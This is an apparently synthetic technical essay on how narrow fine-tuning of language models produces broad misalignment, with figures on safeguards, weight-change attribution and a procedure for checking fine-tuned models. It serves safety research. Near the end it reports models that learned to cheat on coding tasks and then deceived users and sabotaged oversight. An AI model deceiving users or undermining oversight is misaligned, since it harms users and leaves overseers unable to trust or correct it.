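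| LoRA rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The second column matters because a model that answers in code has little chance to give a misaligned opinion. The rate also falls with rank in that column, so the change of format doesn't fully explain the drop.

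Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank adapter is too constrained to learn a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. They suggest that training instead strengthens a direction in the model's activations that already represents a misaligned character, or "persona", and that happens to help with the task. In support, they found that the insecure-code adapter's weight change was 3.7 times as concentrated on that direction as a random change, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. Wang and colleagues had found similar directions in GPT-4o. Adding one to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

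The proposal doesn't explain every case. The misaligned rate fell as rank increased only in the 32-billion-weight model. In the 7- and 14-billion versions, it stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Bad medical advice caused about 22% misaligned answers in the largest model even when all the weights were free to change, so misalignment doesn't require a limit on how the weights can change. Removing the persona direction from a model trained on an openly harmful task lowered its rate from 21% to 10%, so about half the effect had other causes. When the researchers steered training on medical advice away from the direction, the rate rose from about 24% to about 50%, which shows that blocking one known route to a broad change can make the change broader.

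### Narrow and general solutions

If training can fit the same examples with either a narrow or a general change, it matters which one is easier to reach. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that general misalignment needed a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment and was a more stable solution. A KL penalty for departing from the original model suppressed the general solution, but the misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty.

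The two-weight example has all these properties. The narrow solution is four times as long as the general one. To make training find it, we can add a penalty to the loss, which is half the squared error on the training inputs. The penalty is half the squared movement on unrelated inputs, (2a)²/2. The narrow solution is then the only minimum, but gradient descent approaches it slowly. It first reaches a compromise near a = 0.25 and b = 0.03, where both kinds of output have moved by about 0.5. If training stops there, the task is only half learned and about half the side effect remains. The curvature along the remaining path is 0.12, compared with 4.25 for training without the penalty, so the rest of the error shrinks about 35 times as slowly.

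The narrow solution is also fragile here. If training reaches it and we then remove the penalty and raise the target for the training output slightly, the gradient still points along (2, 0.5), so every further step moves unrelated outputs 94% as far as the training outputs.

Real networks may have other solutions that are both narrow and easy to reach. Zhang and colleagues looked for them by varying the learning schedule on one narrow task. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, but they tested only that task and certain schedules.

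Kaczér and colleagues measured the trade-offs of several safeguards meant to keep the change narrow. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. One safeguard adds λ × KL to the loss, where λ = 0.1 and KL measures the difference from the original model on the training data. Another mixes in 5% of general instruction data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions and to held-out questions from the training task.

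| Training data | Unrelated: no safeguard | Unrelated: KL penalty | Unrelated: mixed data | Task: no safeguard | Task: KL penalty | Task: mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 52.8% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 35.8% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 18.2% |

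The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad effect but also 31% to 62% of the behaviour that the data taught. The loss of taught behaviour is unsurprising, because the penalty discourages departures from the original model on the training inputs themselves. On a harmless task that gave arithmetic symbols new meanings, models trained with the penalty scored 1% or less, while models with ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% to 38%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese.

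Mixing in other data avoids most of this drawback, because the training loss then depends directly on some unrelated inputs. The choice of examples matters. Kaczér and colleagues picked answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. The misaligned models were trained on the other harmful datasets, so the method didn't require a misaligned model for the task being trained. Each figure comes from a single run. Even with the mixed data, 11% to 15% of answers to unrelated questions were incoherent, compared with 1% for the original model.

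For the legal and security data, the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at least as often as to questions from the training task. Incoherent answers account for part of this. Among coherent answers, both rates are close to a third for each dataset, if both columns count all answers. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in difficulty, but it shows no sign that the training subject limited the effect.

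### Ranking the parts of a weight change

A finished fine-tuning run may contain some parts that serve the task and others that mainly cause side effects. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, tried to separate them by ranking the rows of the weight change. They write the partly changed weights as

W + ατ,

where τ is the task vector and each row has its own α between 0 and 1.

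The method learns a score s for every row in three repeated steps:

1. Draw a random budget k, the number of rows to keep.
2. Set each α to σ(s + c), where σ is the curve 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the same constant c for all rows makes the αs add up to k.
3. Run the partly changed model on training examples, and use the gradient of the training loss to adjust the scores.

For example, three rows with scores of 2, 0 and −1 get αs of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10 when k = 1, and 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41 when k = 2. The order is the same for every budget, so each larger selection includes all the rows in the smaller ones. To test the ranking, Arora and colleagues keep the full weight change in the top-ranked rows and restore all the others to their original weights.

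They fine-tuned instruction-following models on 7,200 examples per task. Two tasks taught harmful medical or financial advice. The others taught harmless habits that software can mostly check without a second model as judge:

- answering French prompts in German, Russian or Chinese, tested on English prompts
- writing in capitals or in lower case, tested on prompts in the opposite case
- writing like a pirate, tested on ordinary English prompts
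- using British spelling, tested on prompts with American spelling

Keeping 0.1% of the rows recovered nearly all of the improvement in loss on held-out examples, but less of the improvement on the training examples. Much of the remaining change therefore seems to store details of individual examples. Less than 1% of the rows was enough to restore the trained behaviour on prompts of the intended kind, but it usually took more rows for it to appear on other prompts. In some of the 16 settings compared, keeping a selection of the rows, usually under 0.1%, preserved the intended behaviour and removed almost all of the off-target behaviour.

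The ranking uses only the training loss, so the researchers did not fit the separation to the off-target prompts that revealed it. But the trained behaviour did not separate from the side effect in every task. In Qwen 2.5 14B, harmful medical advice and misalignment on other subjects appeared together as the researchers added rows. The same happened with British spelling and, in Gemma 2 9B, with the task about capitals and lower case. For these combinations of model and task, no cut-off in the ranking gives the trained behaviour without the side effect. A ranking that also penalised off-target behaviour might still have such a cut-off.

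Keeping only some rows makes the weight change smaller, which could explain part of the successful separations. If every row had changed by the same amount, keeping 0.1% of them would leave a change 3% as long as the original. An off-target effect that needs a longer change would then disappear whichever rows remained. Arora and colleagues compared their ranking with random order and with gradient-based rankings. One could also multiply the whole weight change by a constant, chosen to give the same level of trained behaviour as the kept rows, and check whether the side effects are larger than with those rows. Another limitation is that they sampled only the most probable answer to each prompt, which misses side effects that make a bad answer more likely but not the most probable.

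### Counting forgotten answers one by one

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose answers it used to get right, and average accuracy gives only loose limits on how many. If a share p of answers is correct before fine-tuning and a share q afterwards, the share of questions that went from right to wrong is

at least p − q (or zero, if accuracy rose), and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q.

If a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 68% after fine-tuning, it may have forgotten the answers to anywhere from 2% to 32% of the questions, because newly correct answers can offset losses. Llama-3.3-70B's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after training on risky financial advice, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. If the score is the share of questions answered honestly, the model switched from honest to dishonest answers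 on between 10.1% and 53.8% of them.

An evaluator who saves both models' answers to each question can count the forgotten questions instead of relying on this range. The count needs the same allowance for guessing and sampling noise as Harmon and colleagues' figures. Sorting the forgotten questions by subject shows whether the loss is concentrated near the training task or spread over many areas.

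### Traces of the training topic on unrelated text

A fine-tuned model can process unrelated text differently even when its answers look normal. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues looked for such differences in 33 models fine-tuned from seven original ones. The fine-tuned models had been trained on false facts, bad advice, a hidden word for a guessing game or, in one case, a preference for cats.

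Researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 10,000 texts from ordinary pretraining data. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted each average into a model, using a prompt that makes the model name a token related to what was inserted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". Across types of training and models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic.

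Adding an enlarged copy of the average difference while the model wrote made the topic even clearer. The financial model, for example, wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 identified the general training objective in 91% of the models when it had both kinds of evidence and up to five exchanges with each model. Without this evidence, it identified the objective in 39% of the models, even with 50 exchanges.

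The enlarged copy exaggerates the effect, so these results alone don't show that ordinary outputs change. In a second, more direct experiment, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation along the average difference with its value in the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning text in all three models they tested. On unrelated text, it lowered the loss in two of them, so the trace had been making their predictions slightly worse there. In the third, the effect was no larger than for a comparison direction.

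They suggest that the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. Their results with mixed data fit this explanation. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training texts greatly weakened the traces, and with equal numbers of each, the investigator could no longer identify the objectives reliably. However, with the extra data, one small Llama model also learned the false facts less firmly. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

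Measuring each text's own difference along the average direction would show how many of the 10,000 texts share the shift, which the average alone can't show. Recording the KL divergence on each text would also be useful, since a shift in activations matters to users only if it changes the output.

### A procedure for checking a fine-tuned model

1. **Choose the prompts before training.** Collect held-out examples of the task, prompts that resemble the task without belonging to it, and unrelated prompts. The unrelated group should contain a random sample of ordinary requests as well as questions chosen to provoke bad answers. Decide which changes are intended and set the tolerance.
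2. **Measure the noise.** Run the original model at least twice on every prompt. If possible, also train a control on the same inputs with good answers.
3. **Compare the outputs prompt by prompt.** Measure the KL divergence on fixed text, sample answers from both models, and record changes in format, refusals and correctness as well as harmful content.
4. **Scale the weight change.** Test the weights W + ατ for values of α from below zero to about 2, as in a size sweep. For LoRA, this only requires multiplying the adapter by α.
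5. **Look for the cause of any side effect.** Rank the parts of the change, or retrain with some unrelated data mixed in, and repeat the test on prompts that played no part in these choices.

Counting the prompts a change affects takes more samples per prompt than estimating an average across prompts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used 240 broad prompts with four sampled answers each, or 960 answers per model, which gives a fairly precise average. But if a prompt produces a misaligned answer 20% of the time, all four samples will look normal in 41% of cases, so a count of affected prompts would be much too low. Measuring KL on fixed text avoids this problem because it uses the model's probabilities directly.

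Testers may also be able to choose sensitive prompts in advance. Zhang and colleagues could use the original model's activations on the test prompts to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that activity along their persona direction sometimes rose before sampled answers showed any misalignment, so it is a useful additional warning.

Multiplying the weight change by a factor α below 1 shows whether the task can work without the side effect, while a factor above 1 makes rare effects easier to see. Suppose the log-odds of the trained behaviour are −3 + 6α, and those of a harmful answer to an unrelated prompt are −9 + 4α. Raising α from 1 to 2 then increases the probability of the harmful answer from about 0.7% to about 27%.

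| α | Trained behaviour | Harmful answer to an unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 27% |

At α = 1, the model as trained, a hundred sampled answers to the unrelated prompt have a 51% chance of containing nothing harmful. At α = 2, the problem is obvious. An effect that appears only above α = 1 might not exist in the model as trained, because a larger change can switch on units that were off. Finding such an effect is a reason to take more samples at α = 1, or to measure the probability of the harmful answer there directly.

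If a model's output changes by no more than the tolerance on each of 240 randomly chosen prompts, it could still change by more than that on up to about 1.25% of similar prompts. This figure doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt, such as long conversations or requests containing a rare phrase that triggers the behaviour. Benchmark scores add little reassurance, because they can stay about the same while many individual answers change.

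The test also covers only the effects that someone thought to measure. Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment on their usual prompts, but in other tests the models deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

Finally, a test result applies only to the weights tested. Adding the same change to another fine-tuned model can cause new side effects unless the two changes satisfy weight disentanglement. Further training can also remove side effects or bring them back. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Soligo and colleagues' narrow solution became general again after a little training without the penalty that had kept it narrow. A model that passes the test therefore needs retesting after any further training.
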